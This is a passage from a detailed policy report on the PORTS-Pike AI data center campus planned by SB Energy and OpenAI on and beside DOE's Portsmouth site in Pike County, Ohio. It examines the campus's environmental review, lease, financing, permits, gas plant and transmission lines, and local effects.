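DOE cleared the lease with a categorical exclusion, the lightest form of environmental review, which agencies use for types of action that normally have no significant effect on the environment. The exclusion for the Batch 1 property, B1.24, covers transfers and leases. An officer ticks boxes to confirm that the action fits the category, that no unusual circumstances could make its effects significant, and that DOE has not split up a larger project to qualify. DOE does not have to ask for public comments.

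The best argument for using the exclusion is that signing a lease does not disturb any land. During the first phase, the company mainly studies the site. DOE could review construction later, once a design provided real figures for power, water, noise and traffic. A full study in 2025 would have relied on guesses about a campus that might never be built. DOE had also used B1.24 for the temporary arrangement with SODI in 2016 and for the 100-acre Paducah lease, so using it for SB Energy followed earlier practice.

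But as DOE worded the exclusion in 2011, B1.24 applies only if the foreseeable uses of the property would neither release harmful substances at dangerous levels nor significantly change its environmental effects. Data centers were a foreseeable use because they were the purpose of the lease. Building part of a 10-gigawatt campus on vacant federal land would change the effects a great deal. The 2016 case is a weak precedent because SODI wanted to write plans, market the land and open a laboratory.

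Separate reviews also risk making a large project look like a series of small ones. DOE issued one exclusion for the lease and another for the site assessment, and each is easy to defend alone. NEPA is meant to inform decisions before an agency commits itself, but a review that comes after DOE has promised the land to a developer may have little influence on the result.

Whether DOE made such a promise depends on the lease. If DOE can still refuse construction after the first phase, or attach conditions to it, the exclusion is reasonable for what is mainly a permit to investigate. If the lease requires DOE to let the company build once it has its permits, DOE should have studied the campus before signing. The forms include neither the lease terms that would settle this nor reasons for the ticked boxes. Publishing the lease, with commercial prices removed if necessary, would help outsiders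 judge whether DOE chose the right level of review.

The Hall Amendment and the state's role do not fill this gap, because they deal mainly with whether the land is safe to use, while NEPA also covers a project's potential effects on its surroundings.

### Did cleanup and land transfers make the campus possible?

DOE credits the cleanup at Portsmouth and Paducah for its success in finding new uses for both sites, and it often mentions the transfers to SODI in the same accounts. The connection to the campus is weaker than these accounts suggest.

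The deeds transferred 354 acres to SODI, which has committed nearly all of them to Trillium, Oklo and Hecate. The 189 acres for SB Energy's project remained federal property and were leased separately under different rules. DOE could have signed that lease without transferring any land to SODI.

The transfers may have helped indirectly. They gave DOE, SODI and Ohio EPA practice in preparing land for industry, and they showed investors that the government was willing to give up some of the site. SODI and Ohio University also spent years collecting maps and utility information for possible tenants. None of this proves that SB Energy would have gone elsewhere without it.

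How much the cleanup helped depends on whether the parcel was contaminated. Howe describes redevelopment at Portsmouth as taking place both on land that was never contaminated and on land that DOE has cleaned up. If the 189 acres were never contaminated, the cleanup did little to make them usable, although it may have reassured the company about the neighboring land. If crews had to remove contamination from the parcel, DOE's claim is much stronger.

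The power lines and water supply that make the site attractive to a developer date from the enrichment plant. Latitude Media credits the cleanup with leaving them in place, but in 2017 DOE planned to demolish the utility systems it owned. The cleanup will matter more if the campus spreads into areas where crews are still working, because the company could not build there until they finished.

### If DOE wants the land back

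Because the government still owns the 189 acres, a future administration might want to end the lease. Latitude Media argues that data center tenants have less protection than companies with offshore energy leases, because no law says what DOE would owe them.

Between March and July 2026, the Interior Department agreed to pay four groups of offshore wind developers about $2.7 billion to give up nine lease areas. The money came from the Judgment Fund, a Treasury account for settling legal claims against the government. Seven states sued, arguing that the payments were illegal, partly because Congress had already set rules for compensating companies when the government cancels an offshore lease. The case was still pending that summer. Tony Irish, a former Interior Department lawyer, warned that a later administration could use the same method against a fossil fuel project or a data center.

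The wind developers accepted the payments and left by agreement. Their cases show that a government can spend public money to end projects it dislikes, but not that it can evict a tenant who wants to stay, or do so without paying.

Latitude Media also traces DOE's power to lease the Portsmouth land to the Atomic Energy Act and general property law, and says Congress wrote the relevant section of that act for an entirely different purpose. DOE's own form relies on the Hall Amendment, which Congress wrote for leasing surplus land at nuclear sites. The outlet's main point still holds, because the Hall Amendment has no formula for compensation either.

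Without a formula, the answer would depend first on the lease. It may let DOE end the agreement for a stated reason, or for no reason after giving notice, and may limit what the company can recover. If DOE broke the lease, the company could sue for breach of contract. In *Mobil Oil v. United States* (2000), for example, the Supreme Court ordered the government to return $156 million to two oil companies after a new law broke the terms of their offshore leases.

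A refund of that kind would be poor compensation for a data center tenant. The oil companies recovered what they had paid for their leases, whereas most of SB Energy's money would go into buildings and equipment. Its lenders will want to know who owns these when the lease ends and whether DOE must pay for them. They will also look at the renewal terms, because OpenAI's planned lease of the campus would reportedly run for 20 years, twice the longest basic term that the Hall Amendment allows.

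Latitude Media lists Oklo's reactors and the hydrogen plant among the projects on federal land, but this risk does not apply to land that the companies have bought from SODI. The deeds ended federal ownership of that land. To take it back without the owners' consent, the government would have to condemn it and pay fair market value, as it did with the farms in 1952.

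## The March 2026 announcement and the companies behind it

The Department of Energy (DOE) leased land to SB Energy's subsidiary during a national effort to put AI data centers on federal sites. Portsmouth was on DOE's first list of candidates but was not among the four sites DOE then opened to competing developers.

### Federal land for AI

In January 2025, days before he left office, President Biden ordered the Energy and Defense departments to identify federal sites that they could lease for AI data centers. The Trump administration took up the idea under two orders that President Trump signed later that month, one on removing barriers to American leadership in AI and one on expanding energy production. On April 3, the Department of Energy (DOE) named 16 of its sites as candidates and asked companies how they would use them. According to the department's *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites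 Across the Country* (2025), the sites already had energy infrastructure, and DOE could speed up permits there for new power plants, including nuclear ones. DOE wanted data centers to start operating by the end of 2027.

In July 2025, Trump signed another order to speed up federal permits for data centers. That month DOE chose the first four sites, all of which, like Portsmouth, have a nuclear past: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River, a nuclear weapons site in South Carolina. DOE was still evaluating others, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025).

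Each of the four then held a public competition. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power* gives the dates.

| Site | Call for proposals | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | September 9, 2025 | November 7, 2025 |
| Oak Ridge | September 30, 2025 | December 1, 2025 |
| Savannah River | September 30, 2025 | December 6, 2025 |
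| Paducah | October 31, 2025 | January 30, 2026 |

Developers could see in advance what DOE was offering, which at Paducah was about 785 acres. They also knew that DOE would compare their technology, finances and plans for getting permits.

### How DOE came to choose SB Energy

Perkins Coie listed no call for proposals at Portsmouth, and the dates leave little time for one. DOE cleared the lease of the 189 acres on November 17, 2025, before proposals were due at Oak Ridge, Savannah River or Paducah. Four months later, it presented SB Energy as its partner.

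At Savannah River, almost ten months passed between the call for proposals and the choice of a preferred developer. In July 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) chose Amentum, which also part-owns the company demolishing X-333. The choice only opened negotiations over a lease. When announcing it, NNSA (2026) still counted only four sites where DOE had decided to invite private developers.

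DOE therefore probably dealt with SB Energy directly, although its March 2026 announcement and fact sheet do not explain the choice. Part 770, the regulation DOE cited when it cleared the lease, allows a company to propose a use for a parcel without waiting for a competition.

Trade policy may also have played a part. The Commerce Department was a partner in the project, and most of the money for the power supply was to come from Japan under a trade agreement. Few rivals could have matched SB Energy, which had a Japanese parent and, by February 2026, a public plan for a 9.2-gigawatt gas plant, according to Bloomberg Government's *SoftBank-Backed Firm to File for IPO on Data Center Ambition* (2026).

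Dealing with one company saved time, but it left the Department of Energy (DOE) without competing offers, so outsiders cannot judge whether another developer would have paid more rent or more toward the cleanup. Rivals also had little warning. DOE cleared the lease five weeks before its December 23, 2025 review of the year at Portsmouth and Paducah, but in that review it promoted Paducah as an AI site and did not mention a data center at Portsmouth.

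### The event of March 20, 2026

Energy Secretary Chris Wright, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum came to Piketon for the announcement. Wright spoke, as did Tim Walsh, the head of DOE's cleanup office. Photographs in Newsday (2026) also show Lutnick and SoftBank's chairman, Masayoshi Son, speaking. The other guests included state politicians and representatives of a Japanese trade agency and AEP Ohio, the electric utility that will build the new transmission lines.

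DOE called the event a groundbreaking, and the guests posed with shovels, but construction was still some way off. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reported in *Route 23, Ohio* that satellite images from late October and early November show cleared land near the first two building sites but no foundations.

The figures came from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) and its fact sheet from the same day, *The Department of Energy is Ensuring Affordable Energy Access in Ohio* (2026).

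| Figure in March 2026 | What it covers | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigawatts | The data center | OpenAI has leased about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity, which needs about 10 gigawatts of generation |
| 10 gigawatts, including 9.2 of gas | New power plants connected to the grid | The gas plants have neither financing nor construction under way |
| $33.3 billion | The 9.2 gigawatts of gas plants | Expected from Japan, but SB Energy has no funding agreement with either government |
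| $4.2 billion | New 765-kilovolt lines, four substations and other grid upgrades by AEP Ohio | SB Energy has promised to pay |
| No figure | Building and equipping the data center | No published budget |

The two 10-gigawatt figures should not be added together, because one is the power to be generated and the other is the power the campus would use. DOE did not say what kind of plant would provide the 0.8 gigawatts that gas does not. Some news reports described the generation as "up to" 10 gigawatts, but the companies have since promised at least that much.

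### Money announced and money committed

The $33.3 billion would pay only for gas plants, though it is often attached to the whole project. The Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026), for example, is a notice about both the data center and its power supply, and it quotes the local congressman, Dave Taylor, welcoming a "$33 billion investment in this area." The computers alone would cost far more. NVIDIA, which will supply them, expects $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue from each generation of its equipment in a little over half the campus.

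The money for the gas plants is part of the $550 billion that Japan agreed to invest in the United States under the trade deal. DOE acknowledged that the governments had also announced the gas plant funding before March. The data center and its connection to the Portsmouth site were new in March.

Eight months later, the funding for the gas plants was still only expected. SB Energy described the arrangement in its filing to sell shares to the public, which Cape Fear Advisors examined. A SoftBank affiliate would operate the plants for a company owned jointly by the Commerce Department and an arm of the Japan Bank for International Cooperation, a state lender. The funding was "subject to political and budgetary processes." SB Energy had signed no agreement, binding or otherwise, with any government body on who would fund, build, own or operate the plants.

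In March, by contrast, DOE said SB Energy planned to build the plants itself. The data center's developer would now depend on two governments for most of its electricity. In an amendment on November 19, SB Energy stopped describing the plants as not yet "contracted" but still called them "not yet financed or constructed." Nine days earlier, SoftBank had taken a $3.7 billion charge to step back from power equipment reservations. SB Energy maintains that it has access to enough turbine reservations to stay on schedule.

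The promise to pay for transmission is firmer because it specifies a payer, an amount and a purpose. DOE says SB Energy will pay, and the companies repeated the commitment in August, this time as "at least" $4.2 billion. Protecting other electricity customers also depends on a special rate, under which the project would pay for power plants and lines whether or not it used them. This rate was not yet settled in March, when DOE wrote that SB Energy and AEP "will agree" to it.

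DOE's fact sheet describes SB Energy's offer to help fund the cleanup as part of the lease agreement, though it still gives no amount. If the lease does contain that promise, DOE could enforce it.

### What the new name covers

Supporters of the enrichment plant called it the "A-Plant" in 1952. According to the Department of Energy, Walsh told the audience at the March event that people would soon call it the "AI Plant". The official name was the PORTS Technology Campus.

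This name belongs to SB Energy's project. DOE still calls its own reservation the Portsmouth Site, and the new name did not change who owns the federal land or who must clean it up. Some early reports applied the name to the old plant itself. CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*, for instance, described the plant as "now being branded" that way.

The name also made the project's location less clear. On the day of the announcement, *Feds announce huge natural gas plant, data center project in southern Ohio* (Donaldson, 2026) reported that the whole project would be on DOE land. In its application for help with federal permits, SB Energy instead placed the data center complex on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the site.

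Since August 2026, SB Energy, OpenAI and NVIDIA have called the project the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus. The older name still appears in government documents. Both names refer to the same project, and the terms that Pike County (2026) published for comment in November use both. NVIDIA has mistakenly said the campus is in the city of Portsmouth.

### OpenAI's leases

In March, the campus had a developer but no announced tenant. On August 17, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, agreed to take the whole campus, about 8 gigawatts. That figure counts only the electricity that reaches the computers, so it is smaller than the 10 gigawatts in DOE's announcement.

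SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centers and lease them to an OpenAI affiliate for 20 years. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) gave the term as ten years, but the companies put it at 20 in all their own statements. On the federal part of the campus, OpenAI would lease from a company that is itself a tenant.

The investor site SentiSense's *SB Energy files for IPO backed by Nvidia's $3 billion investment* reports 17 lease agreements, which is consistent with Pike County's terms for up to 17 buildings. The contracted total of 8,024 megawatts also divides evenly by 17, giving 472 megawatts per building.

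SB Energy plans to hand over the buildings in phases from 2028 to 2032. Even on that schedule, the campus will miss the end-of-2027 target that DOE set when it listed the 16 sites. OpenAI (2026) expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028, mostly through AEP's existing equipment. Any further capacity will require new power plants and transmission lines. Most of the campus therefore depends on the Japanese money, though the first phase could go ahead without it.

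OpenAI will pay rent only as finished capacity becomes available, and it has said the project depends on infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing. The leases also let the tenant leave in some cases if SB Energy misses milestones, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The leases are still much stronger evidence of demand than the March announcement, because a named customer has now signed them.

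### NVIDIA's guarantee

The value of a 20-year lease depends on the tenant's ability to pay. NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* explains that the leading AI companies are growing faster than their credit, and that lenders may not finance such large projects based only on these companies' promises to pay. NVIDIA has therefore agreed to back part of OpenAI's obligations. In return, the campus will use only NVIDIA's computing equipment.

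The guarantee is limited in several ways:

- It covers the first 4.25 gigawatts, or nine of the 17 buildings if they are all the same size.
- It applies to defined parts of the rent and power payments and to some of the loss in the buildings' value, up to a total of $105 billion.
- It pays out only if the tenant becomes insolvent or fails to make good on missed payments.
- It takes effect building by building as each one enters service, between 2028 and 2030, and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent.

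NVIDIA has an option to provide guarantees for the other eight buildings. If it declines, OpenAI will have to find another guarantor, according to SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank's SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026). SB Energy can end leases if it does not receive the required guarantees in time.

The guarantee's main weakness for the site is that it protects SB Energy and its lenders only after a building is finished and leased. If the money ran out during construction, the guarantee would not cover the unfinished building.

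Axios expected the deal to revive worries about circular financing, in which AI companies fund one another's purchases. NVIDIA has invested in both SB Energy and OpenAI, and OpenAI will fill SB Energy's buildings with NVIDIA's products. NVIDIA denies that this is circular, noting that OpenAI will pay the rent. That answer is incomplete, since OpenAI plans to pay partly with money from investors, including NVIDIA. The arrangement will work if enough customers outside this group pay for AI, but otherwise all three companies will be in trouble at the same time.

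### SB Energy's share sale

SB Energy started in 2019 as a developer of renewable energy and turned to data centers only in 2025, according to Latitude Media. In January 2026, SoftBank and OpenAI together invested $1 billion in the company, and the investment firm Ares supplied another $800 million, as OpenAI (2026) announced. NVIDIA has since paid $1.5 billion in advance for shares. All of this money went to the company as a whole, not to the Piketon campus alone.

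On September 1, 2026, SB Energy publicly filed to list its shares on the Nasdaq. It reported a loss of $3.2 billion for the first half of the year on revenue of $139 million, nearly all of it from energy projects. Most of the loss was a paper loss from a rise in the estimated value of warrants, or rights to buy shares cheaply, that the company had issued, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion*.

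The company also reported a backlog of about $430 billion in future income from signed contracts, which it can collect only after it builds the data centers. When it filed, it had two under construction, both in Texas, while Piketon remained "under development", according to Four Points News' *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (2026). The Texas projects account for only about 0.8 of the 8.8 gigawatts that SB Energy has under contract, and Piketon accounts for the other 8.

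News reports put the planned share sale at $5 billion to $7 billion. That autumn, SB Energy was considering a delay until December or the following year, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*. By the end of November it had updated its filing with third-quarter results but had not set a price. NVIDIA has agreed to buy another $1.5 billion of shares alongside the sale, but the agreement expires if the purchase has not closed by May 15, 2027.

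A delay of a few months would not stop the campus by itself. Even a successful share sale would raise only a small fraction of the data centers' cost, so SB Energy would still have to borrow most of the money. But investors' reluctance to buy the shares could also make lenders more cautious, and the gas plants would need their own financing.

### One tenant for the whole campus

SB Energy told investors that it is "substantially dependent" on OpenAI, according to International Business Times' *SoftBank's SB Energy Files for IPO* (2026). At Piketon it depends entirely on OpenAI, which has leased every planned building. If OpenAI needed less computing in 2030 than it now expects, SB Energy would have little reason to finish the later buildings, and DOE could be left with unused leased land. NVIDIA argues that other companies could take over the space, since its equipment suits many kinds of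 customer. That is plausible for a finished building with power, particularly while computing is scarce, but much less plausible for several gigawatts at once during an industry-wide slump. OpenAI has a reason to stay, because its shares and warrants in SB Energy would lose value if the campus failed. Piketon has relied on a single company before, and that company, USEC, was able to close the diffusion plant by a vote of its board.

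## Where the campus is to be built and which approvals it needs

Most of the 17 buildings that OpenAI has leased will stand on private land, much of it farmland, next to the old plant's reservation. SB Energy's lease from the Department of Energy (DOE) covers only 189 acres. DOE controls what happens on those acres, while approvals for the private land come mainly from the US Army Corps of Engineers and Ohio's agencies.

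### Private land and federal land

The Department of Energy's April report, *Special Report Details World's Largest AI Data Center at Portsmouth Site* (2026), describes a data center "on leased land" at the site. But Forster reported in *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (2026) that SB Energy had been surveying private parcels since late 2025, months before the March ceremony. SODI's Kevin Shoemaker told the Portsmouth Site Specific Advisory Board in April that the companies had secured a lot of property, probably through options to buy.

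In June, an SB Energy spokesperson told Forster that the company would build on both federal and private land, for a combined 10 gigawatts. The company had not yet decided how much to build on each.

SB Energy has given several figures for the private land. The largest, about 2,700 acres, is in *Portsmouth Data Center*, its notice to the federal Permitting Council. The company's first application to Ohio EPA covered 1,016 acres, and it later halved that area, according to Forster (2026) in *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations*.

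| Document | Private land | The 189 leased acres as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the Permitting Council, about June 2026 | About 2,700 acres | 6.5 percent |
| First Ohio EPA application, May 28, 2026 | 1,016 acres | 16 percent |
| Revised Ohio EPA application, autumn 2026 | Under 500 acres | More than 27 percent |

The first two documents each describe the whole 10-gigawatt complex, so the leased land would be between 6.5 and 16 percent of the total. It could be as little as 5 percent if the planned gas plant's 770 acres are in addition to the 2,700. SB Energy told Forster in November that it still planned 10 gigawatts, as "multiple standalone projects", and that the revised application did not include all of them.

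Salley (2026) found in *Beyond the PORTS Fence* that SB Energy had told investors it expected to put a substantial majority of the buildings on private land. At the density in the company's first Ohio EPA application, 189 acres would hold about three of the 17 buildings. Baxtel's data center directory entry, *SB Energy*, says the lease is for only the first building.

At least four-fifths of the campus, measured by land or by buildings, would be outside the area that DOE has leased. The 189 leased acres are probably outside Perimeter Road, so they may not have held any plant buildings. The campus would therefore be mainly a new development beside the old plant, with only a small part on the plant's land.

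Three companies, Woodburn Heights, Green Eyes and Roe Farms, owned most of the parcels in the May application, and SB Energy had options to buy that land. In its notice to the Permitting Council, SB Energy calls the private land "SB Energy-owned", which seems premature. An option lets a developer decline to buy a parcel if a survey finds a problem, so the boundary could change again.

### The approvals and where they stand

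No single agency decides whether the campus should be built. Each one rules on a particular effect or structure.

| Approval | Agency | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permit to fill streams and wetlands | Army Corps of Engineers | Application of May 27 delayed; no permit reported |
| Consultation on protected bats | US Fish and Wildlife Service | No outcome reported |
| State water quality approval | Ohio EPA | Application of May 28 revised; no decision reported |
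| Stormwater authorization for construction | Ohio EPA | Approved for at least some of the work |
| Air permits | Ohio EPA | No approval reported for the gas plant |
| Certificate for the gas plant | Ohio Power Siting Board | Public hearing due on December 10 |
| Certificate for the main power line | Ohio Power Siting Board | Public hearing set for October 27; no decision reported |
| Approval for the gas pipeline | Depends on the route and operator | Proposal only |
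| Construction on the 189 leased acres | DOE | Site assessment cleared in April; no decision on construction reported |

The data centers themselves do not need a certificate from the siting board. On November 19, the board approved gas plants for two data centers in Fairfield and Pickaway counties, but it has no authority over the data centers, according to the state notice in Pickerington Online's *OPSB Approves Natural Gas Power Plant in Millersport* (2026).

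### Streams, wetlands and bats

Under the Clean Water Act, a builder needs the Corps' permission to fill federally protected streams or wetlands. SB Energy applied for an individual permit, which requires the Corps to review the specific project, rather than a general permit for minor work. Before the Corps can issue the permit, Ohio EPA must either certify that the work will meet state water standards or waive certification.

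SB Energy sent Ohio EPA maps of two possible layouts. One had clusters of smaller buildings and would not affect any streams or wetlands. The other had fewer clusters of much larger buildings and would do the most damage. The company preferred neither and told Forster it would develop a final layout during the permitting process.

That makes the application harder to judge, because the damage depends on where the buildings go. If the harmless layout is practical, regulators can also ask why SB Energy needs to fill any wetlands.

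The Corps permit would be late because SB Energy had redrawn the project area to avoid a cultural site, according to a Permitting Council document from late September. The document, which Forster quoted, also states that the change greatly reduced the effect on "sensitive cultural resources and other areas". SB Energy told him that it had several reasons for dropping parcels, including keeping the development in one piece.

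Neither the company nor the Corps has said what the site is. Agencies often withhold the location of archaeological sites to protect them from looters, so the silence is not suspicious in itself. But it prevents outsiders from checking whether the new boundary leaves enough room around the site.

The Fish and Wildlife Service has to consider how construction would affect the northern long-eared bat, an endangered species that roosts in trees in summer, and other bats that may live there. The first step is a biological assessment of those effects. SB Energy told the Permitting Council that consultation was under way, but the company had only "initiated conversations" about starting the assessment.

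The bats could delay work on wooded parcels, but not on open farmland. Wildlife officials in Ohio usually ask builders to cut trees between October and March, when bats are not roosting in them. If SB Energy does not cut the trees on a parcel this winter, it may have to wait until October 2027.

### What FAST-41 does

Congress created FAST-41, a federal program that coordinates permits for large infrastructure projects, in 2015. The Permitting Council, which runs the program, added the campus on June 16, 2026, and says the campus was the first project in a new category for high-performance computing.

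SB Energy based its request on three conditions: the project would cost more than $200 million, needed a NEPA review, and did not qualify for a shortened one.

Coverage gives the company a timetable for its federal permits, posted on the council's public dashboard, and an office that presses agencies to keep to it. It also cuts the time opponents have to challenge a federal permit in court from the usual six years to two.

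FAST-41 does not approve a project or relax the standards it has to meet. The Corps can still refuse the permit, and a missed deadline does not result in automatic approval. The timetable binds Ohio's agencies only if the state chooses to take part.

FAST-41 did not keep the Corps permit on schedule, but the public learned the reason for the September delay because the council had to explain it. That information may be the program's main benefit for residents.

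SB Energy asked the council for help only with the Corps permit and related approvals on private land, and its notice says it was not requesting help with DOE permits. The private land is therefore getting a fuller federal review than the public land, which DOE leased under a categorical exclusion. SB Energy itself thinks the complex beside the site needs more than a shortened review, so DOE would find it hard to justify allowing data centers on the 189 acres without further study.

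If SB Energy applies for permits for its "standalone projects" on the private land one at a time, each agency could judge only a small part of the damage. DOE's separate exclusions for the lease and the site assessment raise the same problem. The Corps could reduce this risk by asking for a map of all 17 buildings, the power plant and the connecting lines before it decides on any of them.

### The autumn filings

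The applications became more specific in September and October. Salley found plans in Ohio EPA's records for six large data center buildings near Bobo Road, a separate computing and data storage development along Dutch Run Road, and a gas power plant of up to 1.77 gigawatts. The plans also include substations, high-voltage connections, extensive grading and a 33-mile gas pipeline.

If the six buildings are of average size for the campus, they would provide about 2.8 gigawatts of computing capacity, roughly a third of what OpenAI has leased. The filings are better evidence of the company's plans than the March announcement because they tie particular buildings to particular land, though they are still mostly requests.

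The exception is the stormwater authorization, which Ohio EPA has approved. It requires the builder to control runoff and keep mud out of streams while the ground is bare. It allows earthmoving to begin but does not permit the company to fill a wetland or run a gas turbine.

Air permits will matter most for the power plant. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and Ohio EPA has to set limits on them before construction. The data centers may need air permits too if they have diesel backup generators. Since the company plans to build in phases, neighbors will need to know whether the agency is assessing emissions from one phase or from the full 10 gigawatts.

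### The gas plant

SB Energy showed its plans for the power plant at an open house in Waverly in the summer of 2026. The plant would occupy 770 acres just south of the old enrichment plant, according to Inside Climate News' *The Coming Out Party for the Country's Largest Gas Power Plant*. The company wants the first 2,000 megawatts running by the end of 2028. Later phases would bring it to 10,000 megawatts, more than any gas plant now operating in the United States.

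DOE's March figures covered 10 gigawatts of generation but only 9.2 gigawatts of gas plants. A company official said SB Energy would arrange the other 0.8 gigawatts itself. That remainder appears to be gas too, since the display showed a 10-gigawatt gas plant.

The plant would use three kinds of turbine. The smallest resembles a jet engine and can change its output quickly to follow the data center's demand. A larger model is more efficient. The largest works in a combined cycle, using its hot exhaust to make steam that generates more electricity.

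The 1.77-gigawatt plant in the autumn filings is probably the first phase, although its capacity is slightly below the figure given at the open house. Even if fully approved, it would supply less than a fifth of the planned power.

It is less clear who will be responsible for the permits. SB Energy's staff presented the plant to residents, but the company told investors that a SoftBank affiliate outside its control was developing it. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026), SB Energy said the permits were the responsibility of the plants' developer and owner. The siting board's certificate will show residents which company has to meet its conditions.

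The siting board has to consider whether the plant would do as little environmental harm as is reasonable and serve the public interest. Its recent approvals in Fairfield and Pickaway counties show that it is willing to license large gas plants for data centers. The plant in Fairfield County will have a capacity of 1,350 megawatts, not far below the first phase at Piketon. But the plants for Piketon, unlike those two, will connect to the grid, so they also depend on new transmission lines.

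### The pipeline and the power lines

The existing gas supply cannot run a plant of this size. SODI's presentation to the Portsmouth Site Specific Advisory Board lists a single 8-inch line, and a line that size typically carries tens of millions of cubic feet a day. By a rough calculation, 10 gigawatts of efficient gas plants would burn about 1.5 billion cubic feet a day at full output, and the first phase alone would need close to 300 million.

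The gas plant therefore needs the 33-mile pipeline from the start. If the pipeline is part of an interstate system, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission will have to approve it. If it stays within Ohio's own network, the decision will probably go to the siting board. Either way, the project will affect landowners along the route as well as the campus's neighbors.

The main power line is further along. AEP Ohio's transmission company wants to build 51 miles of 765-kilovolt line, the highest voltage on the American grid. It would run from the new Baku substation near Piketon through Pike, Jackson and Gallia counties to the Gavin substation. The siting board must approve the line before construction can start, according to *Hearing set Oct. 27 in Jackson on 51-mile Baku-Gavin line* (Salley, 2026). Three environmental groups opposed to the project held information sessions before the October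 27 hearing.

Gavin is near Cheshire, the site of Kyger Creek, one of the two power stations that once supplied the diffusion plant. The new line would so bring power to Piketon from the same part of the Ohio Valley, but for a much larger customer. PJM Interconnection, which runs the regional grid, has told federal regulators to expect about 9,570 megawatts of demand from the data centers.

According to Salley, PJM's filing also places the planned gas-fired generation at the Gavin end of the line. That conflicts with the plan SB Energy showed residents, which put all 10,000 megawatts beside the old plant. The filing may describe where the generators would connect to the grid rather than where they would be built, or the companies may intend to generate some of the power elsewhere. The location affects how much pollution Pike County would receive and how heavily the campus would depend on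 the line.

### Hearings in the autumn

Residents have had several chances to comment, each on only one part of the project. The power line hearing in October was in Jackson County. An event about a water permit followed on November 4 at the Pike County YMCA, and there was an open house on November 12.

One source also listed an Ohio EPA information session and antidegradation hearing for the evening of November 12 at a Piketon hotel. Ohio holds antidegradation hearings when a project would lower the quality of a stream or wetland. Buckeye Country 105.5's *Public Meeting(s) on Part of Massive Data Center Planned for Pike County* (2026) could not confirm the event and later added that it had probably been rescheduled.

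The station did confirm the siting board's hearing on the gas plant, at 5 p.m. on December 10 in the Piketon High School auditorium. After trying to work out what was happening, its reporter concluded that he could "understand why anyone would be confused and bewildered." A calendar covering all the agencies would be a simple improvement. The dashboard doesn't provide one, because FAST-41 deals with federal permits and most of these hearings are held by the state.

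### What the old site supplies

The diffusion plant left behind some useful infrastructure, though it is a poor match for the campus's largest needs.

Of the site's features, its transport links suit the campus best. The site has 12 miles of rail that connect to a Norfolk Southern main line, which could help bring in heavy equipment such as transformers and turbines. It is also near the intersection of two four-lane highways, US 23 and Ohio 32, but it is unclear whether those roads can handle tens of thousands of construction workers.

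The site's two well fields can supply 40 million gallons of water a day, and the site uses less than a twentieth of that. A separate drinking water system can treat 5 million gallons a day. The data centers may need little of this water because SB Energy plans closed-loop cooling, according to SiliconANGLE. Closed-loop cooling recirculates the same liquid instead of evaporating large amounts of water, as the diffusion plant's cooling towers did.

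The power plant could use more water than the data centers if it cools its steam by evaporation. SB Energy would need an agreement to draw on the site's wells, since a land lease or the purchase of a neighboring farm does not necessarily include water. The advisory board has long asked DOE to arrange such utility agreements for new industry.

The site's grid connection is valuable for the first phase but far too small for the rest. The old plant's switchyards could provide 2.2 gigawatts, and its peak demand was probably no higher, so at 10 gigawatts the campus would need at least four and a half times as much power as the plant did.

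The first 800 megawatts, by contrast, are about a third of what the switchyards could once deliver. OpenAI expects that phase to draw mostly on AEP's existing equipment. This lets SB Energy start before the new line and power plant are ready, an option few other rural sites could offer. The rest of the old supply went to other customers after DOE cancelled its power contract.

### From the ceremony to construction

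Construction did not begin with the March 20 ceremony. SB Energy applied for its Corps permit more than two months later. By contrast, its Cosmos project in Texas, which is under construction, had all the material permits it needed by September, according to Four Points News.

In October SB Energy said clearing and grading would start within weeks, according to Baxtel. By early November, satellite images showed cleared land but no foundations. In mid-November a spokesperson told Forster that the company was starting to grade a limited area where it already had the necessary permits, and that the work would not disturb any waterways.

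| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Groundbreaking ceremony | March 20, 2026 |
| Grading of a limited area | Beginning in mid-November 2026 |
| Start of construction on the first 800 megawatts | Expected by the end of 2026 |
| First data center capacity | 2028 |
| First 2,000 megawatts of gas power | Planned for the end of 2028 |
| Completion of the campus | 2032 |

The target for the first phase is still 2028, the year the companies gave in March, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*. That is plausible for 800 megawatts if SB Energy can keep the first buildings away from streams and use the existing grid. The delay to the Corps permit would then matter less at the start than later.

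The gas plant's schedule is tighter. After the hearing on December 10, the companies will have about two years to get the remaining approvals, finance and build the first phase, and bring in gas through a pipeline that is still only proposed. The smaller turbines may help, since builders can usually install them faster than a combined-cycle plant. If the gas plant or the power line is late, SB Energy could still open the first buildings but would not have enough electricity for most of the others.

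## Jobs, housing and public trust in Pike County

Building the campus by 2032 could take more construction workers than Pike County has people. The 2020 census counted 27,088 residents, about 1,600 fewer than in 2010. Residents have also heard large promises about this site before. Diffusion ended there in 2001, and two centrifuge projects fell short.

### Dependence on the site

Pike County has one of the lowest median household incomes in Ohio and one of the highest unemployment rates, according to Inside Climate News. Recent census estimates put roughly one resident in five below the poverty line. Waverly, the county seat, has about 4,100 people.

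The old plant is still a very large employer for such a small place. DOE reports more than 2,200 workers at the site, equal to about 8 percent of the county's total population, although some of them live in neighboring counties. Most of the jobs depend on federal cleanup money. Centrus, the enrichment company, had about 150 operating staff when its expansion began.

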